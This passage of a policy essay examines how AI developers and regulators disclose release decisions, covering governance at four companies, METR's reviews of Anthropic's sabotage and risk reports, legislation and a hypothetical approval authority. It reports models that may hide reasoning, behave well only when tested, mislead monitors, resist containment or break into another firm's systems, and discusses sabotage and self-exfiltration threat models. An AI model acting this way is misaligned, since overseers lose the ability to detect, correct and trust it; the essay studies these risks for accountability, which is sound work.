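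The public tier should include the vote, the standard, the strength of the evidence and a brief summary of the main arguments, as well as the rating. A rating alone leaves out the vote and the minority's reasons, just as a bare announcement of approval does. If the public tier omits these details, most of them will end up in the lab-confidential tier, and the developer could quote the flattering parts, much as drug companies did with the FDA's rejection letters.

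Classification can also keep information from people who need it. A company's engineers might be unable to read a classified finding about their own model, and so unable to fix the problem. The body would need to write them a version that described the weakness without revealing any intelligence source.

### A finding without its method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about discoveries they had decided not to publish (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery. They said they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

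The announcement combined a gist with restricted access to the full findings. Readers could check some of it.

| What the companies said | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | Only through others who knew more, such as the US government |
| Each company found them separately | Nothing, without the methods or dates |
| They don't affect NIST's newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers | That those standards use different mathematics, but not that the weaknesses leave them untouched |
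| They are not an immediate threat to the public | Nothing directly |
| Both companies will finish switching to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 | Partly, since anyone can see which encryption a public website uses, but not what a company uses internally |

Outsiders also had some independent confirmation. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered the discovery new and valid. The United States had briefed the agency, so the agency's view is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone but weaker than a fresh analysis by cryptographers unconnected to either government.

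Official summaries of secret evidence about encryption flaws found by AI models did not quite agree. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's separate notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but nobody without access to the evidence could check. Agencies that share a secret should agree on one summary before any of them publishes.

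The reassurances may also have helped people looking for clues, because by naming the safe standards the companies narrowed the range of those that might not be. They could hardly have avoided this, since people needed to know which systems to move to. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected the type of mathematics that protects Bitcoin transactions. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, so investors may have been guessing.

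Withholding the method was reasonable here, since an organisation can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind. The gist is much less useful for judging the unreleased models. The companies promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but gave no test results for those safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether either model would be safe to release, or safe for the companies to keep using themselves.

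## What AI developers and their overseers publish about release decisions

In December 2026 AI companies still make most release decisions themselves. They publish a great deal about their models, including test results, descriptions of safeguards and, in Anthropic's case, an outside reviewer's criticisms, but much less about how they decide. They often explain why they thought a model was safe enough to release, but rarely disclose who objected or whether anyone voted.

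### Who decides at four companies

OpenAI has two safety committees. The Safety Advisory Group consists of staff, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (April 2025). Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the group recommends safeguards for a model and the company's leaders accept or reject them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board, and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member but left in 2024, and OpenAI declined to comment on his departure.

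Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Kolter confirmed his four-person panel could hold back a model but wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI's users found out only because a lawyer could question him under oath during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He testified that the panel had delayed releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

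*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its models had broken into another AI company's systems. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

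Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who hold no shares in Anthropic and can appoint board members. Both the board and the Trust must approve the risk assessment if a major part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic has announced that the four trustees now include Ben Bernanke, who reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting.

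Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who decides. Its 2025 versions require an internal governance body to accept the safety argument before Google widely releases a model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from 2025, leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates, who receive a written recommendation from staff.

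| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, on staff advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Who else can stop a release | The board and its safety committee | The board, and in some cases the Trust | Unclear | Unclear |
| Votes and minutes | Not published | Not published | Not published; unclear whether anyone votes | Not published; unclear whether anyone votes |
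| Reasons | In system cards and announcements | In system cards and risk reports | In model cards and safety reports | In some model documents; unclear for individual decisions |
| Internal dissent | Not published | Staff reviewers' criticisms, in 2025 | Not published | Not published |

"Unclear" means that the company's public policies don't settle the point. None of the four discloses nearly as much as the Bank of England, which publishes each member's vote and reasons. Two executives who decide together may have no vote to publish, but they could still say whether their advisers agreed with them.

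### What system cards and risk reports leave out

A system card is a document about a new model that its developer publishes around the time of release. It usually describes the model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour in tests and its safeguards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, also has a section with results from an internal survey and examples of the model falling short of human researchers, according to its table of contents. The survey is the closest thing in the card to a vote, but it concerns what the model can do rather than whether to release it.

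In a risk report, a company covers its models together and makes a case for how much danger remains with its safeguards in place. Anthropic promises one every three to six months.

| | System card | Risk report | Record of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | With a new model | Every three to six months | With the decision |
| Subject | One model's abilities and behaviour | Overall risk from several models | The choice between releasing, restricting, delaying and refusing |
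| Whose view readers get | The company's | The company's, sometimes with an outside review | Each decision-maker's, including any minority's |

A risk report comes closer to a reasoned report than a system card does. Under Anthropic's policy, the report must explain why the benefits justify the risks and review any decision since the last report to use a risky new model inside the company. But the report may appear months after the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case in numbered claims, followed by the ways they could be wrong. In one section, Claude, the company's own AI, reviews the assessment. The report covers models as of 15 July, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, published on thezvi, that a gap of this length matters more now that models improve so quickly.

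The company also sets the standard it applies. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that Anthropic narrowed this in 2026 to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report concedes that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic published the change with its reasons, so readers can judge whether the new wording is better. Still, Anthropic could change its own threshold, whereas the Bank of England can't change its inflation target when inflation is high.

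OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained one important judgement. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described the evidence for this as preliminary. Readers could see that OpenAI had become more certain and that the rating required stronger safeguards, but not what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether Kolter's committee had asked for changes.

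Securities law can also give a company a strong reason to disclose a judgement. In November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold in its policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November said the company had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, said with some uncertainty that this model had not met it.

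Both statements can be true, but the difference could affect whether an outside review is required. Anthropic's policy requires one if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called that a very high bar. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement doesn't yet apply.

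### The 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic began its most complete effort to explain its decisions before any rule required it. On 28 October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on whether Claude Opus 4 might, without anyone telling it to, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called this sabotage risk, judged it very low but not negligible, and meant the exercise as practice for more capable models. Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months, so nobody could use the report to contest its release.

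Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Both reviewers saw evidence that the public did not, and both broadly accepted the conclusion while criticising parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every criticism and that more time might have resolved some disagreements, but they published anyway. The result resembles the FDA's file on eteplirsen, except that the reviewers and the company agreed about the outcome.

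Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report examined nine ways a model could cause lasting damage, such as corrupting safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself outside the company. It also made three general claims about Opus 4, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed separately.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | METR's view | One of METR's objections |
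|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks | Agreed | With an expensive set-up, it might reliably do software tasks that take an hour |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agreed | It might not need to write down a simple bad motive in order to act on it |
| It is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | It might recognise a test and behave well only there |

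The second objection concerns the model's written reasoning. Opus 4 can work through a problem in text before it answers, and Anthropic can search that text for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if training has taught the model to leave such signs out. A developer could do that by accident, for instance by penalising a model whenever it writes about cheating. The model might then keep cheating but stop writing about it.

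METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the best evidence for outside review in the exercise, because a reviewer who had only read the draft would probably have accepted the first answer.

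METR classed three of its remaining disagreements as significant. The first was that the model might hide bad goals without writing about them. The second was that Anthropic had been too confident that Opus 4 was not recognising its tests. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it worked out how difficult it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR thought existing models might be capable of some sabotage without good precautions. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones; the final version listed three significant and nine minor, a few of them new.

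None of this changed METR's conclusion that the risk was low. METR based that conclusion partly on experience with earlier models and on the limits of what Opus 4 could do. The argument from limited capabilities will get weaker as models improve, so the unresolved objections matter more for later models than for Opus 4.

### What METR said about the redactions

Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one another, and how far its internal research had progressed. It said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It marked every redaction and asked METR to comment publicly on their scope, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance, and whether they affected any disagreement.

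METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked them accurately, which a reader of the public version could not have checked. The only redactions METR thought mattered to its assessment covered evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of this evidence. The published report then disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, but METR could not verify the estimate.

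METR also disclosed limits on its own work. It had wanted to check the company's answers with staff who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one. The two organisations had a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, but it made no changes. A public authority would need stronger guarantees, because a company that can read a review first might block it.

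METR's reviews of OpenAI models have worked in a similar way. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Sato said it had left out some details of OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but that none of these cuts had affected its conclusions.

### Later reviews

METR has since reviewed several more Anthropic documents, and it has become more critical.

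| METR's review | What it covered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Weak reasoning in several places, and doubt that Anthropic's tests could detect hidden bad behaviour |
| May 2026 | February risk report, on AI automating research | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | August risk report, on the same subject | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |
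| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Conclusions published, but not most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version Anthropic released in February and one of a revision METR received in March. In its review of the first version, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour were. In May, METR (2026) again published both an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic had not yet revised its public report, so readers could see which arguments had needed fixing. Central bank minutes rarely show this, because staff settle the wording before anyone outside sees it.

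METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with this extra material, METR did not find the February report persuasive. That verdict is more informative than the same verdict from someone who had read only the public version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but not about how confidently Anthropic could rule out the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. This does not prove METR right about the July models, because Anthropic was relying on what it expected from future models.

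The redactions had grown too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Its motive may have been safety as well as commercial advantage, and outsiders have no good way to tell which mattered more. METR could publish its broad conclusions, state that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but the public now has to trust METR's judgement, whereas in 2025 it could check most of the argument itself.

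Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it approves the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, as both The Next Web and thezvi noted. METR's November review covered only the section on automated research. The trustees may have had good reasons for not requesting a review, but they have not had to explain their decision.

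### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board, which publishes far more about its decisions, though it rules on social media posts and not on AI models. The board issued its first rulings in January 2021. Meta pays for it through a trust, so that executives can't simply cut off the money after a ruling they dislike. A panel of five members considers each case, and a majority of the whole board must approve the panel's decision.

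The board then publishes a long written decision with the facts, the rules it applied and its reasoning. If some members disagree, the decision describes what "a minority" thought and why, but it does not name them or the members of the panel. Readers get the counter-argument, and anonymity gives some protection to a member whose view angers a government or a group of users. But readers can't find out whether the same members always dissent, or whether a member changes her mind after a company offers her a job.

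Meta must obey the Oversight Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, and it has generally complied. It must also respond to the board's wider policy recommendations, normally within 60 days, but it doesn't have to adopt them. By the board's count, Meta has acted on roughly three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes partial changes and work still in progress, and the board often depends on Meta for information about what Meta has done.

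Meta has refused some of the board's most awkward requests. In June 2023 the board ordered it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. Both the recommendation and the reply were public, so anyone could see what the company had refused to do.

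The board has also had trouble getting evidence. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it reported that the company had refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and had answered two only in part. Later that year, the Wall Street Journal revealed how a programme called cross-check gave prominent users special treatment, and the board concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming about it. An AI safety body that depends on a developer for evidence should report unanswered questions in the same way. It could do so without revealing hazardous detail, and the developer would find a long list of them hard to explain.

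### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027 and creates a state office to oversee them.

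Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are complying with the AI Act. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

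| | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from using models inside the company |
| RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full report, including how the company decided |

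So the most useful document about a release decision goes to officials in Brussels, and the public may see only a summary. None of the three requires a company to publish a vote or an internal objection. The rules on using models inside the company are even weaker, although some of the most capable models may never be released.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds an outside check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what to measure the companies against. If the auditors report only to the companies and the government, the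 public will learn little beyond the fact that an audit took place.

Governments have not explained their part in these decisions well either. OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 while American officials reviewed the security risks. DW, citing Axios rather than an official decision, reported that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

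### What Congress might add

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The proposals would give that regulator different decisions to explain.

| Proposal | What it would add | What the regulator would have to explain |
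|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Why it blocked a model, with no fixed standard to measure it against |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Every approval as well as every refusal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Decisions about models still in development |

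The MONITOR Act would probably produce the most useful record, because officials would have to take a position on models that turned out to be safe as well as unsafe ones. Under the other two, the public might hear from the regulator only when it intervened, and would struggle to tell whether it had carefully decided not to act on a model or had never examined it.

The Freedom of Information Act would already require a federal AI regulator to publish its final opinions in cases it decides, including dissents. A regulator with more than one member would also have to keep a public record of how each member voted. Exemptions protect trade secrets and classified information. A regulator with a single head would have no votes to record, so Congress's choice between a director and a commission would affect transparency a good deal.

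Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI. If such a body were outside government, the Freedom of Information Act would not normally cover it. For example, the Act does not cover the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private regulator of American brokers. The founders would have to write any duty to publish votes, reasons and dissents into the body's own rules.

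### Disagreement that reaches the public through the press

When a company has no way of publishing internal disagreement, journalists may do it instead. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that the models were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or misled monitors about it.

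Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said how many staff had objected or what the decision-makers thought of their arguments.

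The report is valuable because no official document had revealed the extent of these doubts. But readers can't tell whether "many" means thirty people or a thousand, how many had worked on the models' safety, or whether they were all worried about the same model. Nobody can compare their predictions with what happens later, as outsiders could with Unger's predictions about eteplirsen. Sources also choose what to pass on, and colleagues who think the models are safe have less reason to talk to a reporter.

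Under its policy, Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full risk report, invites internal comments before the executives decide, and sends those comments to the board and the Trust afterwards. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who thinks a decision is wrong even though it follows the policy can comment on the report. But the policy doesn't give her the formal right to a panel, a written answer and an appeal that a dissenting engineer has at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

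Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed some releases because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. METR and two other organisations now have "employee-like access" to its models.

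These are real reasons, and no law required Amodei to give them. But news reports differed over what the company had delayed. CyberScoop described a six-week delay to a model's release, to be extended if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, while the headline of Lotz (2026) was *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A short notice for each decision, giving the model, the activity on hold, the reason and the date of the next review, would have left less room for confusion. OpenAI has moved some way towards this for training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. Publishing a summary of each document, with any objections from the staff who reviewed it, would be a small further step.

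## Applying the practices to a contested model release

In this hypothetical case, a public authority with seven members must approve an AI model before its developer can release it. The developer wants to offer the model to everyone. The authority votes 4–3 for a restricted release. For 180 days, organisations that pass an identity check may use the model on the developer's computers, and nobody may download it. Members A, B, C and D form the majority. Members E, F and G would refuse approval because they think the tests understate how much the model could help someone misuse biology.

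They disagree mainly about one trial. Eighty people with basic scientific training attempted a harmless planning exercise that needs some of the same skills as dangerous laboratory work. Of the 40 who had only ordinary search tools, 4 succeeded (10%). Of the 40 who also had the model, with its safeguards off, 7 succeeded (17.5%). The difference is 7.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is

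1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.175 × 0.825/40) = 0.15

or 15 points either way. Each term under the root measures how far luck could move one group's result, and it shrinks as the group grows. So the model may have made people slightly less likely to succeed, or it may have added as much as 22.5 points, which would more than triple the success rate. To cut the margin to 5 points, the testers would need nine times as many people, or 360 in each group.

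All seven members accept these figures. The authority can publish them, because they don't tell anyone how to do anything dangerous.

### What the authority publishes, and when

An independent reviewer checks whatever the authority withholds. She is an expert with security clearance, appointed by the legislature for a single fixed term, and the authority can't dismiss her or cut her budget. If she thinks a passage should be public and the authority refuses to publish it, she can announce that they disagree and ask a judge to decide.

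| Document | Author | Readers | Deadline | Withheld | Who checks the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | The chair, in wording all seven members have seen | Everyone | Same day | The evidence | The reviewer, before publication |
| Reasoned report | Staff, with the majority's approval | Everyone | 21 days | Hazardous detail and trade secrets | The reviewer |
| Signed dissents | The dissenters, jointly or separately | Everyone | With the reasoned report | Hazardous detail and trade secrets | The reviewer; the majority has no say |
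| Confidential annex | Staff, plus anything a member adds | Cleared legislators and the reviewer | 3 days | Nothing from the reviewer; intelligence sources from the legislators | The reviewer, who compares the two versions |
| Review of the decision | A panel of outsiders | Everyone | 180 days | Hazardous detail | The reviewer |
| Transcript of the final meeting | Staff | Everyone | 5 years | Passages that are still hazardous | The reviewer then in office, or a court |

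The notice contains the vote, the names on each side, the conditions, the expiry date and one sentence of reasons from each side. Staff finish the annex before the members vote, so the authority can publish the annex's digital fingerprint with the notice and anyone can detect later changes to the evidence.

The restricted release can begin at once, because the developer can switch the model off. If the authority were approving a downloadable model, its permission should take effect only some weeks after the report and dissents are published. Otherwise critics could find a serious mistake when it was too late to correct it.

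Only the last meeting, where members explain their positions, has a transcript. This arrangement is borrowed from the Bank of England. The authority later publishes members' sealed provisional views without names, which would give historians some idea of how much those views had changed before that meeting.

Some of these choices have better support than others. The studies of the Fed are a good reason to protect early discussion, but no one has tested a split between recorded and unrecorded meetings on a safety body. Central banks have published votes for decades without obvious disaster, though laboratory experiments disagree about whether public votes improve decisions. METR's work with Anthropic showed that an outside reader can check redactions, at least when the company cooperates. The deadlines of 21 days, 180 days and five years are judgement calls.

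### What the reasons and the dissent might look like

The majority's public reasons could be as short as this:

> We allow approved organisations to use the model for 180 days. In our main trial, 7 of 40 people with the model completed a harmless stand-in task, compared with 4 of 40 without it. This does not show that the model helps people, but it does not rule out a large effect either. Our decision therefore depends on the restrictions. The developer must check each user's identity, keep records of biological requests and be able to cut off any user within an hour.
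>
> We considered waiting for a larger trial. We decided against it because medical researchers would lose a useful tool in the meantime, and because the developer can withdraw this kind of release. The weakest part of our case is the identity check, which we tested for only two weeks.
>
> We will withdraw permission if the larger trial estimates an increase of 10 points or more, or if the developer cannot keep unapproved users out. We have withheld the task, the model's answers and two descriptions of safeguards, because they could help someone misuse the model.
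>
> Members A, B, C and D

And the dissent:

> We would refuse release until the larger trial is complete. We agree with the majority that the first trial was inconclusive. When the possible harm is this serious, that is a reason to wait.
>
> Participants had the model for one day. Someone planning harm could use it for months and ask for help after each failure, and the trial could not measure the effect of that. The identity check will keep most people out, but one stolen account could be enough.
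>
> Waiting would delay useful medical work by about four months, and we do not dismiss that cost. Member G would have allowed access for ten named laboratories. We would all support the majority's conditions if 360 people in each group used the model for four weeks and the results ruled out an increase of 10 points.
>
> Members E, F and G

Both sides mention 10 points, but they use the figure differently. Suppose the larger trial estimates an increase of 7 points, with a margin of 5, so the true increase could be anywhere from 2 to 12. The majority would let the release continue because the estimate is below 10. The minority would still refuse because the results don't rule out 10. The members therefore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and another trial may not settle that. A legislator who reads both texts can see that the dispute is about the authority's mandate, which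 the legislature could clarify.

The developer also learns that it should pay for the larger trial and strengthen its identity check, and that it might persuade Member G first.

### If the authority refuses

Suppose the authority votes 5–2 to refuse the model because testers found that it gave expert-level help with a dangerous biological task. If no earlier model could do this, thieves would learn from an announcement of "refused on biological grounds" which model is worth stealing, and people with similar models would be more likely to try the same thing.

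The authority could use identical wording for every refusal over severe misuse, without naming the field, so readers would be unsure whether the problem was biology, chemistry or hacking. This works only if the authority uses the same wording even when naming the field would be harmless. It also works poorly for a developer known for biological models, because readers could guess the field.

Sometimes even the neutral wording would reveal too much, for example if someone has just stolen a copy of the model. The authority could then delay the notice for up to 30 days, provided the reviewer agrees in writing and cleared legislators still receive the annex within three days. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, would probably object, since she argued in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that secrecy should cover technical findings but never the existence, length or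 outcome of a government review. Her rule is right for nearly every case, and any exception should expire automatically.

Congress has considered allowing a longer delay before the public is told. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order. The Secretary would have to send the order to congressional committees within three days, but the publication requirement covers only final orders. The public might therefore not learn of a suspension for six weeks unless the developer disclosed it.

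An order to withdraw a model can hardly be kept secret once the model has customers. In June, when the government's export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, the company announced it the same day. Anthropic complained in its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". A developer without those details can't fix the problem or sensibly contest the order. The authority should give the developer's cleared staff its full reasons on the day of a refusal, whatever it tells everyone else.

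The two members who voted for release would have trouble explaining their votes in public. They might think the model adds little because the same information is already easy to find, but they couldn't safely say where. Their public dissent might be two sentences long, with the argument itself in the annex, which would be a real loss to public accountability.

### If the model stays inside the company

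Suppose next that the developer wants to use the model only internally, to write software and run AI research. There would be no customers to warn, and outside researchers couldn't test the authority's claims. But the model could harm people outside the company if it broke into other systems or helped build a dangerous successor.

In a September letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before either kind of use. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict internal use, and a final order doing so would be public. None of these proposals guarantees that the government will explain its decision when it examines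 a model and allows its internal use.

Published company policies would fill only part of the gap. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers' safety frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, but would require developers to publish transparency reports only when they deploy a new or substantially changed model. Readers would know how a company generally makes decisions about internal use, but not when it had made one.

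The authority could publish the vote, the permitted uses, the main safeguards and the review date within 90 days, or on the model's release if that came sooner. It could leave out the model's name and scores, which would reveal to rivals how far ahead the developer was. It should show a fuller version to the employees who work with the model, because they are well placed to notice if the developer ignores a condition, but only if they know the condition exists.

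A dissent about internal use carries an unusual risk, because the model might read it. Suppose Member F thinks the company's monitoring would miss certain kinds of misbehaviour. If she describes the gap in public, the model could find her text in a web search, or a later model could learn it in training. The authority should keep such passages in the annex until the company has fixed the monitoring. It can still publish her conclusion that the monitoring is inadequate.

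### What other proposals would change

De Mooy wrote about an informal American system in which officials could examine models for up to 30 days before release. Some of her demands show gaps in the timetable above.

The hypothetical authority has to explain every decision promptly, but without a deadline for deciding, members could avoid an awkward vote by continuing to ask for more tests. De Mooy would make officials choose from a closed list: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal power. Each outcome would need a written rationale tied to published standards. The authority should adopt this list so that a delay counts as a decision and requires a vote and reasons.

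De Mooy would also allow a model's release by default if the authority misses its deadline. This protects developers from a slow regulator, but it is dangerous when people can download the model. A better default would be a public notice that the authority has missed its deadline, with the reason and an immediate right of appeal. This assumes that wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly delaying it, and a developer losing money each week may reasonably disagree.

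Another gap concerns restricted release. About 100 organisations had early access to models under the American system, and De Mooy pointed out that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. If the authority voted 4–3 to release a model only to "approved organisations", a small university would also be unable to tell whether it could apply without published criteria. The notice should therefore include the criteria, and the authority should later publish how many applicants it accepted and refused.

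The FRONTIER Act goes further than the timetable on how a restriction ends. Every order would have to include the criteria for lifting it and, where possible, how the developer could fix the problem. Final orders would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that some regulators might also order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model. A reasoned report should therefore explain why the majority preferred its own conditions to these.

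The bill is weaker on refusals to lift an order. The Secretary would have to give the developer written reasons for a refusal, but would have to publish only decisions to lift an order. The bill also does not provide a way for outsiders to challenge the Secretary's redactions, although Congress would see the whole order.

De Mooy also warned that a review of a single model can miss dangers that appear when several models work together or gain new tools. The authority should state which version it tested and which tools the model had. Otherwise the developer could connect the approved model to laboratory software that no tester had seen, and customers might assume the approval still applied.

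### Objections

Members will probably sometimes settle the decision in private and then read out prepared positions at the recorded meeting. Sealed views and a log of private talks would discourage this but not prevent it. The public reasons would still be useful because each member has to sign an argument that outsiders can test.

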